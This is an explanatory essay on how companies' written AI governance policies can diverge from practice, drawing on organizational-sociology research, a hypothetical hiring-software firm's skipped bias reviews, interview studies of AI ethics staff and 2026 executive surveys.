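# When companies' written AI governance does not match what they do

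## What does it mean for an AI policy to exist only on paper?

Companies that build, sell or use artificial intelligence increasingly write down how they intend to control it. They publish principles, adopt internal policies, appoint review boards and obtain certificates. An organization's AI governance framework is the set of written rules, roles and procedures by which it says it controls its AI systems. Staff may not follow the framework in their daily work. Organizational sociologists call a lasting gap between an organization's formal policies or structures and its daily practice "decoupling". The idea dates from the 1970s and came from research on schools, hospitals and government agencies, and researchers now apply it to AI.

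A hypothetical 60-person firm sells software that ranks job applicants. Its AI policy, signed by the chief executive, requires a bias review before each release to check whether the new version treats applicants differently by sex, age or ethnicity without good reason. The last four releases had no review, though nobody decided to skip it. The policy named no reviewer, the engineers' release checklist did not mention bias, and each time a customer was waiting for the new version. When a prospective buyer asks whether the firm tests for bias, the sales team sends the policy, believing that the firm follows it.

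### Decoupling and its two kinds

Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that many organizations adopt parts of their formal structure because society regards those parts as proper, and then keep the structure separate from the work so that neither disrupts the other. They used "formal structure" to mean the blueprint of an organization, which consists of its offices, departments and programs and the goals and policies that link them. The usual theory in the 1970s was that organizations have formal structures because these coordinate work well, but Meyer and Rowan started from evidence against it. Researchers kept finding rules that people broke and decisions that nobody carried out.

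They also described how a decoupled organization works. Managers delegate work to professionals and stop monitoring it. Goals become vague or easy to meet. A hospital, for example, aims to treat patients, whether or not they are cured. Data on results become hard to see, and inspection becomes a formality. Some of this fits the invented firm quite well. Its policy promises "fair" rankings without setting a numerical threshold for unfairness, and nobody records which releases were reviewed.

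Meyer and Rowan did not regard any of this as fraud. In their account, a decoupled organization depends on a shared assumption that everyone is doing the job properly, and outsiders such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees support it by taking credentials at face value. Their article is theoretical and argues from examples rather than testing its claims. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012), a later study of 17 multinationals based on 359 interviews, found that decoupling can be deliberate but can also emerge without anyone intending it. Calling a policy decoupled is therefore not an accusation, whereas calling it "ethics washing", the critics' term for companies inventing or exaggerating a concern for ethical AI, usually is.

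The definition also requires the mismatch to be lasting. One missed review is not decoupling, nor is a month-old policy whose procedures the firm is still setting up. There is no agreed number of months or failures at which a delay becomes decoupling, but missing the review for four releases out of four seems well past that point.

In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) described two kinds of decoupling. In policy-practice decoupling, an organization adopts a policy but does not carry it out, or routinely breaks it. In means-ends decoupling, the organization does carry out the policy, but the policy does not achieve its purpose. They argued that attention to the first kind had hidden the second, which they considered more common and more consequential.

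The invented firm is a case of policy-practice decoupling. It could fix that and still end up with the other kind. Suppose it now reviews every release. The reviewer compares the average scores of men and women on a set of test applications, finds that both are 60 points, and signs the form. But customers interview only people who score 76 or more. Suppose also that scores in both groups follow a bell curve, and that the men's scores are more spread out, with a standard deviation of 12 points against 8 for the women. Then about 9% of the men reach 76, compared with about 2% of the women. Men are still about four times as likely to get an interview, even though the firm reviewed every release.

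*Decoupling revisited* (Bromley, Hwang and Powell, 2012) uses "means-ends decoupling" more broadly, to include a practice that runs smoothly but has little to do with the organization's main goals, such as office recycling. For AI governance, the narrower test of whether a policy achieved its purpose is more useful. *Understanding the Implementation of Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Organizations* (Horneber, 2025) uses the term in this narrower sense in a review of earlier research, and concludes that both kinds of decoupling help explain why companies struggle to put responsible-AI policies into effect. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) likewise found gaps between policies, practices and outcomes in interviews with people who do this work, though at companies with roughly 6,000 employees or more, a hundred times the size of the invented company.

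A small organization may be unable to do what it has promised. Bromley and colleagues, who studied strategic planning at 200 charities around San Francisco, say a policy can stay on paper for lack of will or lack of capacity. About half of the charities had annual budgets below $200,000. Under means-ends decoupling, where nobody can tell whether the means serve the ends, Bromley and Powell expect organizations to keep reforming themselves, to grow more complicated inside, and often to divert resources from their core goals. For example, a firm might respond to an ineffective bias review by adding a second form.

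### Four steps at which a framework can fail

A framework does good only if a firm writes it, turns it into controls, and has staff operate them, and the controls then have the intended effect. A control is a specific action meant to put a policy into effect, and it should leave evidence that it happened. Proof that a firm has completed one of these four stages does not show that it has completed the next.

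A firm can easily show that it has an AI policy by producing a dated document that names whoever approved it and lists the AI systems it covers. This is weak evidence that the firm follows the policy, because a competent person can write such a document in an afternoon.

Turning the policy into controls takes more work. "We review for bias before each release" becomes a control when a named person must run a defined test with a defined pass mark, and a failed or missing test holds up the release. The evidence is in the documents and tools the firm uses to organize its work, such as the release checklist, a job description, or the settings of the software that sends new versions to customers. The invented firm already fails at this step. Its engineers did not defy the policy, because they never encountered it in their daily work.

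To show that staff operate a control, a firm needs a record of each time they used it and a separate count of the times they should have. Four review reports would cover every release if the firm shipped four, but only a tenth of them if it shipped forty, so the reports need to be matched against the release log. Dates help show whether each review came before the release. A review that found a problem and caused a delay is also useful evidence. A missing record may mean that nobody did the review, or that somebody did it and wrote nothing down, which is quite possible in a firm of 60 people. An examiner can then ask for other evidence the review would have produced, such as data files or messages between colleagues.

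Asking a firm whether it follows its policy is a poor way to find out. In *Organizing Corporate Social Responsibility in Small and Large Firms*, Baumann-Pauly, Wickert and colleagues (2013) criticized earlier research for relying on surveys, in which firms tend to give socially desirable answers, and on the existence of codes of conduct, which may be a façade.

A policy's effect is the hardest thing to show. In the example, the firm would have to compare the share of real applicants from each group who get through before and after it began its reviews, or between reviewed and unreviewed releases. A vendor may not have this outcome data, because its customers decide whom to interview and may never record applicants' ethnicity.

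Policy-practice decoupling occurs when the policy never becomes a control or nobody operates the control. Means-ends decoupling occurs further along this path, when staff operate the control faithfully but the rankings stay as biased as before.

### Firms without a policy

A firm with no policy at all is easy to confuse with a firm whose policy nobody follows. Two yes-or-no questions distinguish the two cases.

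| | Staff do the bias review | Staff do not do the bias review |
|---|---|---|
| **Written policy** | Policy and practice agree, though the review may still achieve nothing | Policy-practice decoupling |
| **No written policy** | Good practice without paperwork | No control over the risk, and no claim to have one |

Only the upper right cell is policy-practice decoupling. A firm in the lower right cell may be doing just as much harm, but it has not claimed to govern its AI, and a buyer who asks for its policy learns the truth at once. To fix the problem, that firm has to start governing its AI, whereas the invented firm has to find out why its existing rule had no effect.

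Small firms often fall in the lower left cell. Baumann-Pauly and colleagues compared corporate social responsibility (labor standards, human rights and the environment) at five Swiss multinationals and seven smaller Swiss firms in the textile business. The smaller firms met the EU's limit of fewer than 250 employees. The multinationals were good at public commitments and reports, but most lagged in training, incentives and complaint procedures. The smaller firms did much of the work through habit and conversation and wrote little of it down. A manager at one of them said that a responsibility report was expensive and useless, and that the firm did these things anyway.

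Those seven firms show that the pattern exists, but not how common it is, because the researchers picked companies likely to provide rich material, from an industry with a long history of such efforts, and much of the evidence is what owners and managers said in interviews. The same article also gives a broader figure. By July 2012 the UN Global Compact, a voluntary initiative for responsible business, had removed more than 3,670 firms for failing to submit progress reports, and nearly 70% of them were small or mid-sized. This figure is hard to interpret because some of these firms were presumably doing the work without reporting it, others had presumably done nothing, and outsiders cannot tell which were which.

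A missing policy can also be deliberate. In *Decoupling in a Different Way*, a study of American police agencies, Desai (2026) argues that organizations sometimes avoid writing policies for things they visibly do, to keep expectations low and stay free to stop. The more often an agency used a community-policing practice, the more likely it was to have a formal policy for it, but the link was weaker where agencies faced competing outside pressures. A software firm that tests its product might avoid writing a testing policy for the same reason.

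The table simplifies real cases. A firm that reviews two of its four releases fits neither column, and the number of releases it reviewed describes it better than a yes or no.

### Frameworks, firms and audits

The term "AI governance framework" covers several kinds of document. An internal AI policy sets out what a firm's staff may do with AI and who must approve it. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, is voluntary guidance that divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for the system of roles, policies and reviews through which an organization manages its AI. An outside body can certify a firm against the standard, but what the certificate shows depends on its scope.

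The EU AI Act differs because it is law. It bans some uses of AI and attaches duties to others according to their risk. The first bans have applied since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Most duties for high-risk systems, which include recruitment software, have not started yet. Under amendments made in July 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for systems inside other products, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. Until then, if the invented firm sells in Europe and skips a bias review, it breaks its own policy but not those duties. The Act also lets smaller firms keep simpler technical documentation, and the amendments extended this allowance to somewhat larger companies, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Sparse documentation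 at a small firm may therefore be lawful.

A vendor sells or licenses an AI system to others, and a deployer uses one in its own work, though one firm can be both. The Act's terms are provider and deployer, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains as developers and users. The invented firm is a vendor, and a supermarket chain that uses its software to screen applicants is a deployer.

The distinction matters because policy-practice decoupling at a vendor can cause means-ends decoupling at the deployer. Say the supermarket's policy is to buy only hiring tools whose makers review them for bias. Its purchasing staff ask every vendor for a bias policy, and the invented firm sends one it does not follow. The supermarket has then carried out its own policy without achieving the policy's purpose.

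Audits differ by who does the checking. In an internal audit, a firm's own staff, or people working on its behalf, check its work. In a customer audit, the buyer checks the vendor or hires someone to do it. In an independent audit, the examiner belongs to neither side, although the vendor often pays the fee. The type of audit doesn't show how far along the four steps the auditor went. An auditor who only reads documents will find the invented firm's policy in order. An auditor who also asks for the release log and the matching reviews will find that none of the four releases has a review.

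## Why do firms adopt policies they do not carry out?

The invented hiring-software firm never ran a review, but it still benefited from its bias policy because its sales team could send the document to buyers who asked. In Meyer and Rowan's theory, such a document gives an organization legitimacy, meaning that outsiders accept it as well run and keep funding it and buying from it. Some of the best evidence that this works comes from large American companies in the 1980s, where researchers could compare a formal plan with what the company did next.

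### Approval from investors

Large investors in the 1980s wanted chief executives' pay to depend more on results. Many companies responded with long-term incentive plans, which reward executives if the company meets set targets over three to six years. A plan has no effect until the company makes grants under it. *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (Westphal and Zajac, 1998) studied 408 companies from the Forbes and Fortune 500 lists and found 197 new plans between 1985 and 1991. For 102 of them, the company announced no grants.

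Investors rewarded companies for announcing a plan whether or not they went on to use it. Over the two days around the announcement, shares rose 2.13% more than expected in companies that never used their plan and 1.85% more in companies that did. The difference was not significant, and both gains remained about a year later. How a company explained its plan mattered more than whether it used it. Among the unused plans, the two-day gain was 2.83% where the company said the plan would align executives' interests with shareholders', and 1.37% where it did not. Adopting a plan without using it also seems to have reduced the pressure for other reforms. Companies that had done so were less likely in the following years to separate the jobs of chief executive and board chair, a change that many investors wanted.

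*Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans* (Westphal and Zajac, 1994) found that companies more often adopted these plans without using them when the chief executive was powerful or the company had performed poorly. Early adopters were more likely to intend to use the plans, while later ones may have adopted them to gain legitimacy. If AI policies follow the same pattern, a policy that a firm wrote after all its competitors had one is weaker evidence of what the firm does than an early one.

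Share buybacks show a similar gap, though they are harder to interpret. A company that announces a buyback plans to purchase its own shares, which gives shareholders cash that managers could otherwise have spent. *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) followed 544 buyback plans for five years each. The plans came from 412 large US companies, which adopted them between September 1986 and December 1990. In an average year, a company bought only about 9% of the shares available under its plan.

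Companies bought back less stock when the chief executive had more power over the board, measured partly by how many directors had joined after the chief executive took office. The effect was small, with an increase of about one standard deviation in power associated with a drop of roughly 0.4 percentage points in yearly purchases. Companies also bought less when they shared directors with companies that had not completed their own buybacks. Those linked to companies that had bought nothing purchased about two percentage points less than those linked to companies that had bought everything. Westphal and Zajac took this as a sign that executives learn from one another that they can adopt a plan without carrying it out.

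A company may leave a buyback unfinished without having meant to mislead anyone, since the plans set no timetable and it can run short of cash. Baker, Veit and Powell note in *Stock Repurchases And False Signals* that a company cannot legally announce more purchases than it expects to make on purpose, although it has a reason to, because its share price usually rises after an announcement. David Ikenberry, a finance professor who worked on another study of the question, said in the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Some Stock Repurchase Plans Just Empty Promises* that a handful of companies seemed to mislead the market but the vast majority of programs were well intentioned. The incentive plans are better evidence of symbolic adoption, because a company can make a grant whenever it chooses.

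According to Kellogg Insight's *(When and How) Do Markets Learn?* (2008), Zajac and Westphal found that share prices tended to fall on buyback announcements before the mid-1980s and to rise afterwards, as shared beliefs about good corporate practice shifted. A customer's purchasing department is a more likely audience for a small AI vendor than the stock market, but the incentive is similar if that department rewards the written policy and never checks whether the vendor follows it.

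### Laws that do not define compliance

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, identified vague legislation as a second cause. US civil rights law forbids employers to discriminate but does not specify which offices or procedures they must have. In Edelman's account, employers responded with measures that outsiders could see, such as antidiscrimination policies, equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures. As these spread, managers and lawyers came to regard them as compliance. Judges, many of whom had led organizations or represented them as lawyers, then did the same. Edelman called this "legal endogeneity" because the organizations that a law regulates shape what it means.

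*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested the idea on a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. It looked for "deference", meaning that a judge treated the existence of a policy or procedure as evidence against discrimination without seriously examining whether it worked. Deference increased over the period. *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015), a follow-up using the same opinions, reported deference in 20% to 30% of trial court opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35% by 1999. In the appeals courts, the share rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s.

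With each policy or procedure that a judge deferred to without examining it, the employee's odds of winning anything fell to about a third of what they would otherwise have been. A policy that the judge had examined and found adequate went with only slightly lower odds, so an unexamined policy helped the employer nearly as much.

In *Leopold v. Baccarat*, a New York case from 2000, an employee said that her supervisor had harassed her. The company's complaint procedure told her to report harassment first to her immediate supervisor, the person she was accusing, and did not protect her from retaliation. The court acknowledged these flaws but still ruled for the company, observing that "any reasonable policy will do".

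Krieger and colleagues could not tell from written opinions whether deference caused these rulings, since a judge might decide for the employer first and mention the policy afterwards. But the pattern held when they compared opinions by the same judge, and it was stronger among liberal judges, who otherwise ruled for employees more often. Having a policy seems to help the employer in either case. The study shows that courts gave employers a reason to write policies, but it does not show that employers wrote them for that reason.

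Some of the structures did work. Krieger and colleagues cite earlier research in which hiring and promotion goals raised the number of women and minority managers when someone held the organization accountable for meeting them, whereas diversity training did little. If a law required AI systems to be "fair" without defining fairness, vendors would have a similar choice: they could set a passing score and withhold any system that fell short, or they could publish a policy and appoint a committee.

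### Causes without intent to mislead

A firm can also fail to carry out a policy when nobody gains from the failure. The simplest cause is a lack of staff with the right skills. A 60-person software firm may adopt a policy that requires bias testing but employ nobody who knows how to do it. Its chief executive can sign the policy sincerely, assuming that an engineer will work out how.

Conflicting goals are another cause. A representative of the drug company Novartis told Baumann-Pauly and colleagues that integrity standards "are not lived in daily business routines" unless they are part of employees' incentives. At the invented firm, managers praise engineers for shipping on time, and a bias review can only make them late, so the engineers have a reason to skip it even if no manager tells them to.

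Another reason is that some rules do not fit the work. Meyer and Rowan argued that formal rules are general while the work varies with local conditions, so a rule that looks sensible on paper may be wrong for a particular case. Suppose the invented firm wrote its review policy when it shipped four versions a year, and each review takes two weeks. If it later moves to weekly releases, the engineers cannot follow the policy without stopping most of their work. They will probably either ignore it or decide that most updates are not "releases". The second response is harder to detect because every update still called a release has a review.

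The people who do the technical work in AI can help or hinder a new policy. Horneber describes some practitioners as entrepreneurs who start new practices and others as custodians of existing ones. The same policy may therefore be carried out in one team but not in another, depending on who works there.

### The argument from firm size

Research on corporate social responsibility suggests that large firms may be more likely than small ones to leave policies on paper, even though small firms have fewer people to carry them out. Baumann-Pauly and colleagues proposed that large firms find it cheap to talk about responsibility and expensive to practice it, while the reverse is true of small firms. In *Walking and Talking Corporate Social Responsibility*, Wickert, Scherer and Spence (2016) developed this into a theory of "talk" (images and documentation) and "walk" (putting policies, structures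 and procedures into effect).

Publishing a report takes up a smaller share of a firm's total costs as the firm grows. Every firm has to do a certain amount of work to produce one. A company with a hundred times the staff spends more on its report, but not a hundred times more. Carrying out a policy does not become a smaller share of costs, because each additional employee needs training. The owner of a small firm can explain a new rule to everyone over lunch, but a larger organization also needs managers to coordinate departments and check on distant offices.

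| Yearly cost | Firm with 60 employees | Firm with 6,000 employees |
|---|---|---|
| All costs | €6 million | €600 million |
| Public report | €30,000 (0.5%) | €300,000 (0.05%) |
| Training at €500 a person | €30,000 (0.5%) | €3 million (0.5%) |
| Coordination and internal checks | Close to nothing | €3 million (0.5%) |

Practice costs the small firm in the table about as much as talk, but it costs the large firm twenty times as much as talk. Large firms also have more to gain from talk. Baumann-Pauly and colleagues cite evidence that voluntary reporting makes it cheaper for listed companies to raise capital. The theory therefore predicts that large firms will document more than they carry out, and that small firms will do the reverse.

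The Swiss cases fit the prediction. Switcher, one of the small textile firms, told the researchers that it would rather talk to campaign groups regularly than spend its small budget on expensive publications. But the researchers conducted only 15 interviews at the multinationals and 14 at the smaller firms, and they devised the cost explanation to account for these cases, so the cases cannot also test it.

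There is good reason to doubt that the prediction applies to AI vendors. A textile firm that saw no point in a report could choose not to write one, but a software vendor whose large customers demand an AI policy may lose the sale without it. Writing the policy also takes very little work now, because the vendor can adapt a template or have a chatbot write a draft. The vendor can do this without making anyone responsible for carrying the policy out, and nobody at the invented firm has the job of checking for bias. Most of the textile firms also had nobody with the title of responsibility manager, but their owners cared about the subject and staff knew that overseeing conditions at suppliers was part of their job.

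Practice may be more expensive too. A habit of treating suppliers decently can spread by conversation, whereas a bias review requires suitable test data and somebody who understands statistics. If that costs €60,000 a year whatever the size of the firm, it takes 1% of the small firm's budget and 0.01% of the large one's, which reverses the cost advantage the theory predicts. But a small vendor may have only one product to review and one release checklist to change, so the theory could still hold if somebody there wanted the review to happen. Finding out whether it does would require evidence on small AI firms rather than analogies with textiles.

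### Promises that run ahead of practice

Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013) argued in *CSR as Aspirational Talk* that a gap between words and practice can be useful, because companies can improve by announcing ideals they do not yet meet. Employees can cite a public promise when they argue with their managers, and critics can hold the company to it. If firms could describe only what they already did, they would have less reason to commit to anything better.

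The argument is plausible but mostly theoretical, and the studies above provide little evidence for it. In 2007, Baumann-Pauly and colleagues rated Nestlé's dealings with outside groups no higher than the third of five stages, when the company was just starting work on a UN water initiative it had joined. They later noted that it could be placed at the fourth stage. Practice improved after the commitment, as one would hope, but this is only one company, and it might have improved anyway. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), an essay on Edelman's work, still listed as a question for future research the conditions under which symbolic structures might become effective.

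The evidence from incentive plans suggests the opposite. Westphal and Zajac found that every company that made grants under its plan began when it adopted the plan, though they could follow the plans from 1991 for only a year or so, compared with about seven years for the earliest ones. Companies that had left an incentive plan unused also bought back fewer shares under later buyback plans, so they seem to have made another empty promise more often than they caught up.

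These findings may be compatible. Chief executives had little reason to want riskier pay, and nobody else inside the company was well placed to insist on it. A promise is more likely to change what a company does when some employees want it kept and have enough authority to act. An AI policy could meet that condition at a firm whose engineers care about bias and fail to meet it at one where the sales team asked for the policy.

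### Lag, incapacity and deception

If a firm's release log contains no reviews, the firm may be late in carrying out its policy, unable to carry it out, or lying about it. Other evidence is needed to determine which.

A lag is a delay in work that is under way. The firm can say who is responsible and when the reviews will start, and it has set aside time or money for them. Most importantly, it reviews a growing share of its releases. If a firm with four releases a year reviewed one in the first year, three in the second and all four in the third, it was catching up. If it reviewed one, then none, then one again, it was not, even if it had plans to do more. The Swiss multinationals show how hard it can be to tell a lag from a failure to carry out a policy. They joined the UN Global Compact in 2000, and at least seven years later all five were still working on putting its principles into effect.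 "Work in progress" was a fair description of Novartis, where nearly all employees had completed online training and an ombudsperson had been appointed to handle complaints. It fit the other four less well, because most of them were still struggling to set up internal communication.

When the cause is incapacity, there is evidence that people tried to carry out the policy. For example, an engineer asked for test data and never got any, or somebody began a review and gave up. The firm can also test for incapacity by hiring a person who can do the reviews. If the reviews then happen, capacity was the problem. If the new employee spends the year on other things, the cause was probably conflicting goals. Incapacity can also lead to decoupling. A firm that cannot carry out its policy for three years has a lasting gap between policy and practice, even if everyone there regrets it.

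Deception depends on what people knew when they made a claim. Low rates of follow-through cannot prove it, and neither can profit, since the companies with unused incentive plans profited whatever their executives had intended. The evidence would be a message or meeting in which the person making the claim learned that it was false. The invented firm has not deceived its buyer so far, because the sales team believes the policy describes what the engineers do. Suppose an engineer tells the sales manager that nobody has ever run a bias review. If the manager then sends the buyer the policy as proof of testing, the manager is deceiving the buyer, even though the firm's software and release log have not changed.

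## What have studies found inside larger companies?

Researchers can tell from a release log whether a company carries out its AI policy, but they rarely get to see one. Most of what they know about larger companies comes from long interviews with employees or surveys of them. The interviews describe in some detail how other work takes priority over a policy, but cannot show how often this happens. The surveys that seem to measure this mostly measure something else.

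### How a review loses to a launch date

Together, three interview studies cover the staff who review AI products and the managers who ship them. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, a researcher interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on AI ethics at technology companies. The research team also spent about 40 hours in 2022 at public talks, conferences and webinars, but this was not direct observation of product teams. The team contacted more than 150 people, and many of those who declined cited non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers.

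For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people with similar jobs at eight companies between February and July 2023. Eighteen of them worked at companies with at least 80,000 employees, and the rest at companies with 300 to 3,000. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2026), Smith, Luka and colleagues interviewed 25 product managers, who set a software team's priorities and get its product to customers. They also ran an online survey of 303 people in product jobs. Google paid for the study, and a large Californian technology company forwarded the call for interviewees to its staff and partners.

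Product teams told ethics staff that fairness mattered but that there was no time for it before the launch. Open hostility was rare. According to *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, teams often consulted ethics staff only after training a model, when a serious problem was hard to fix by the deadline. One applied scientist who joined a high-priority project three months before it shipped told Ahlawat and colleagues that the instructions were "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." That company had well-defined ethics guidelines and a formal release procedure, so the review could take place on schedule without changing the product. This would be means-ends decoupling, because staff carried out the review but it had no effect.

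Deadlines also led to quick fixes. Before publicly demonstrating its new products, one company added a blocklist of terms for its systems to filter out, and the list broke other systems there.

The reviewers' main difficulty was that they could measure a problem but could not require anyone to fix it. At one company, they got a fairness measure built into the software that engineers use to compare versions of a product, but engineers did not necessarily act on it. At another, ethics staff wanted a generative AI product to refuse certain sensitive requests. The product team kept the feature because it would help sell the product, and accepted stricter limits elsewhere as a compromise. Some reviewers could not test properly. One had to scrape a product's output with scripts because the product team had not provided test access that matched the live version.

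Some companies did better. Interviewees at the more established programs described several checkpoints before release, with named people who had to approve each stage. Senior leaders there read the documentation closely enough to ask whether a team had cherry-picked its data.

Employees also had little to gain from raising a problem. A product manager told Smith and colleagues that promotions depended heavily on shipping products, so anyone who stopped a release without offering a way forward was holding back colleagues' careers. Companies set numerical targets, such as revenue or monthly users, and fairness is hard to express as a number. When one ethics worker recommended a fairness toolkit, engineers asked whether the pass mark was 80% or 85%, and often there was no answer. An intern at a company that made money from user engagement had to show that a safeguard would save more than it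 cost, and never saw anyone produce that evidence. The intern also had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganizing its teams.

Speaking up could also be risky. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work told the researchers he left because he expected to become the whistleblower if a launch went wrong, and to have no protection.

People in these studies disagreed about who makes the decisions. Ethics staff said product managers made them. The product managers said they upheld standards set by senior management, and some assumed another team had already checked. A director at a large technology company said he had never needed the fairness team because each product team had its own standards and procedures. Academics had repeatedly criticized that company for racial bias in its algorithms. Each of these people could sincerely believe that someone else was responsible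 for the review.

These accounts are better evidence about the interviewees' own work than about its results. Many of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed admitted they had little insight into what product teams finally decided. Most interviewees had also chosen to work on AI ethics, so they may notice neglect that others would miss. But such a study could not include a company without ethics staff, so the findings could be biased in either direction. Horneber's review found both kinds of decoupling but adds no new companies to this evidence.

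### What changed after 2023

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence. It reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, in which researchers interviewed, surveyed or otherwise worked with people in the AI industry. The review groups the findings by theme and compares older studies with newer ones.

Responsible AI practice became more professional. In the older studies, many people had never tested a system for bias. Those who had usually acted on their own initiative or after a public scandal, and some found problems by chance. Studies since 2023 describe established test procedures and jobs devoted to responsible AI, and some employees' performance targets now include good documentation. Earlier research found that teams rarely used checklists for fairness, but a 2024 study found data scientists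 and product managers adapting checklist items and building them into their own tools. Deng and colleagues note that the early literature often reported a disconnect between corporate principles and the work of technical teams, and that recent studies point to firmer internal rules, including mandatory checklists and internal audits.

Support and training did not keep up. More than 120 of the 161 studies reported that people lacked the expertise for this work, and a similar number reported that companies gave the work lower priority than other AI development. More than 100 found the available tools and guidance too abstract to apply. Both sets of findings can be true of the same company. For example, a company might create a post for a bias specialist but give that person only two days to test each product.

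Lack of training can lead to means-ends decoupling even when people run the tests. In one study, participants tried to remove bias from a model by deleting the column that recorded each person's sex. This often fails because other information, such as a women's college on a résumé, can indicate a person's sex. In another study, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that their model was fair. A reviewer who saw only the completed test report would have had little reason to object.

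A few of the older studies looked at finance, human resources and healthcare, where privacy and anti-discrimination laws already applied. Companies in these fields often formally required bias testing but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it. These larger companies failed in much the same way as the invented hiring-software firm with 60 employees, so a lack of money cannot be the whole explanation.

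The review has the same weaknesses as the studies it covers. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the 161 studies, with an average of 27 participants. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches people do their work and asks about it, and only two ran controlled experiments. The studies also come mainly from Western countries, though Deng and colleagues give conflicting figures for the share that included US participants, about 80% (130 studies) in one place and 38.42% in another. Only nine studies included participants from Asia.

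The counts are of papers, so if 120 of 161 papers mention low priority, it does not follow that three-quarters of companies neglect the work. Several papers may describe the same few large employers, and a paper is counted even if only some of its interviewees raised the subject.

The improvement since 2023 may also be partly due to who took part. A company with no bias specialists in 2019 had none to interview, while specialists interviewed in 2025 will naturally describe procedures for testing bias. The best way to guard against this is to question the same people again. One researcher did so with 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they reported a broad shift toward treating AI ethics as important. Their answers are evidence that attitudes changed, but weaker evidence about whether anyone reviews releases.

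Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have published studies of the kind they reviewed. They do not seem to have been lenient with the industry, since they warn that the new roles, committees and documents could become "symbolic compliance", which satisfies regulators without changing products. A bigger limitation is that most of the studies concern older, predictive systems rather than generative AI. The review therefore offers little evidence about AI agents, which carry out tasks with limited supervision and which companies were adopting quickly in 2026.

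### What executives report

Surveys of executives are more recent and do cover AI agents. In September 2026, the accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) announced that companies' controls were not keeping pace with their use of AI. *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) covered 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than $1 billion. Of these, 98% reported having a formal AI governance policy, and 26% reported that they could not detect unauthorized AI agents in their own systems.

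Those two figures put the share of companies that have a policy but cannot detect unauthorized agents between 24% and 26%, give or take some rounding. Out of every 100 companies, 2 have no policy and 26 cannot detect the agents. If both companies without a policy are among the 26, the other 24 have one. If neither is, all 26 do.

Whether a company broke its policy depends on what the policy required and what people did, so the survey does not show that about a quarter of these companies break their own policies. A policy might only require staff to get approval before they deploy an agent, without mentioning detection, and everybody might comply. A company can also lack a detection tool and have no unauthorized agents. Conversely, one of the companies with good detection may find unauthorized agents every week and do nothing about them.

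Neely also reports EY's finding that 47% of respondents acknowledged that their company had at some point bypassed governance to meet a deployment deadline. By the same arithmetic, the share with both a policy and a bypass is 45% to 47%. This is direct evidence that companies set policies aside to meet deadlines, as the interviewees had said. But the figure counts a company that skipped one review out of 200 the same as a company that skipped them all, and only the second is clearly decoupled. The figure could also be too low, since executives can report only the bypasses they have heard about.

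In *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*, Gonzalez (2026) describes the same 47% as decision-makers who know that their organization bypassed governance processes "to deploy AI faster". A company with no deadline that skipped a review to save time would fit Gonzalez's description but not Neely's.

Other surveys give very different results on how well companies govern AI. AI, Data & Analytics Network's *Less than half of businesses have an AI governance policy* cites a PEX Network survey that put the figure at 43%, less than half of EY's. Deloitte asked about a "mature governance model" for AI agents rather than a policy. In December 2026, EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* covered a new survey by EY and Oxford Economics that used a stricter test.

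| Where the figure appears | Who answered | What they reported having | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neely, on EY's September survey | 202 senior decision-makers at large US public companies | A formal AI governance policy | 98% |
| AI, Data & Analytics Network | More than 200 professionals | An AI governance policy | 43% |
| Deloitte | 3,235 technology and business leaders in 24 countries | A mature governance model for AI agents | 21% |
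| EconoTimes, on EY's December survey | 1,754 senior business and government leaders | Monitoring, detection and recovery across most or all agents | 6% |

The surveys differ in their questions and respondents, so the fall from 98% to 6% does not measure decoupling. The surveys in the first two rows used almost the same question, yet their results differ by 55 percentage points. Company size probably explains part of this gap, since a company worth a billion dollars is likely to have a legal department to write the policy. The AAA-ICDR Institute, part of an organization that provides arbitration, also limited its study to firms with at least $100 million in revenue. Its results and EY's September figures cannot substitute for evidence on a firm with 60 employees.

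EY and Deloitte sell advice on managing risk, and a finding that companies lack controls helps them sell it. EY also sells assurance, and its September survey found that among companies that put AI deployments through a formal assurance review, 92% discovered problems. This doesn't make the figures false, but a sponsor can choose which questions to ask and which answers to put in the headline. Some questions also can't identify the companies with weak controls, because nearly everyone gives the same answer. In the December survey, according to EY, 99% of organizations reported at least one problem or near miss with an AI agent in the past year that required them to step in.

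Executives may also misjudge their own controls. Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 750 enterprise leaders for AvePoint, which sells data-security and governance products. More than four in five organizations were confident that they could prevent unauthorized access to data through AI, but up to 72% of those had experienced such an incident in the previous 12 months. One incident does not prove that a control is useless, but if most of the confident companies had one, their confidence is poor evidence that their controls work.

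People lower in the hierarchy report on narrower and more concrete matters. In the online survey by Smith and colleagues, 30.0% of respondents had tested generative AI for bias in their work, 25.4% had audited a tool and 19.8% had taken none of the eight listed steps. These figures cover only respondents' own actions, so a company may have tested for bias without its product manager taking part.

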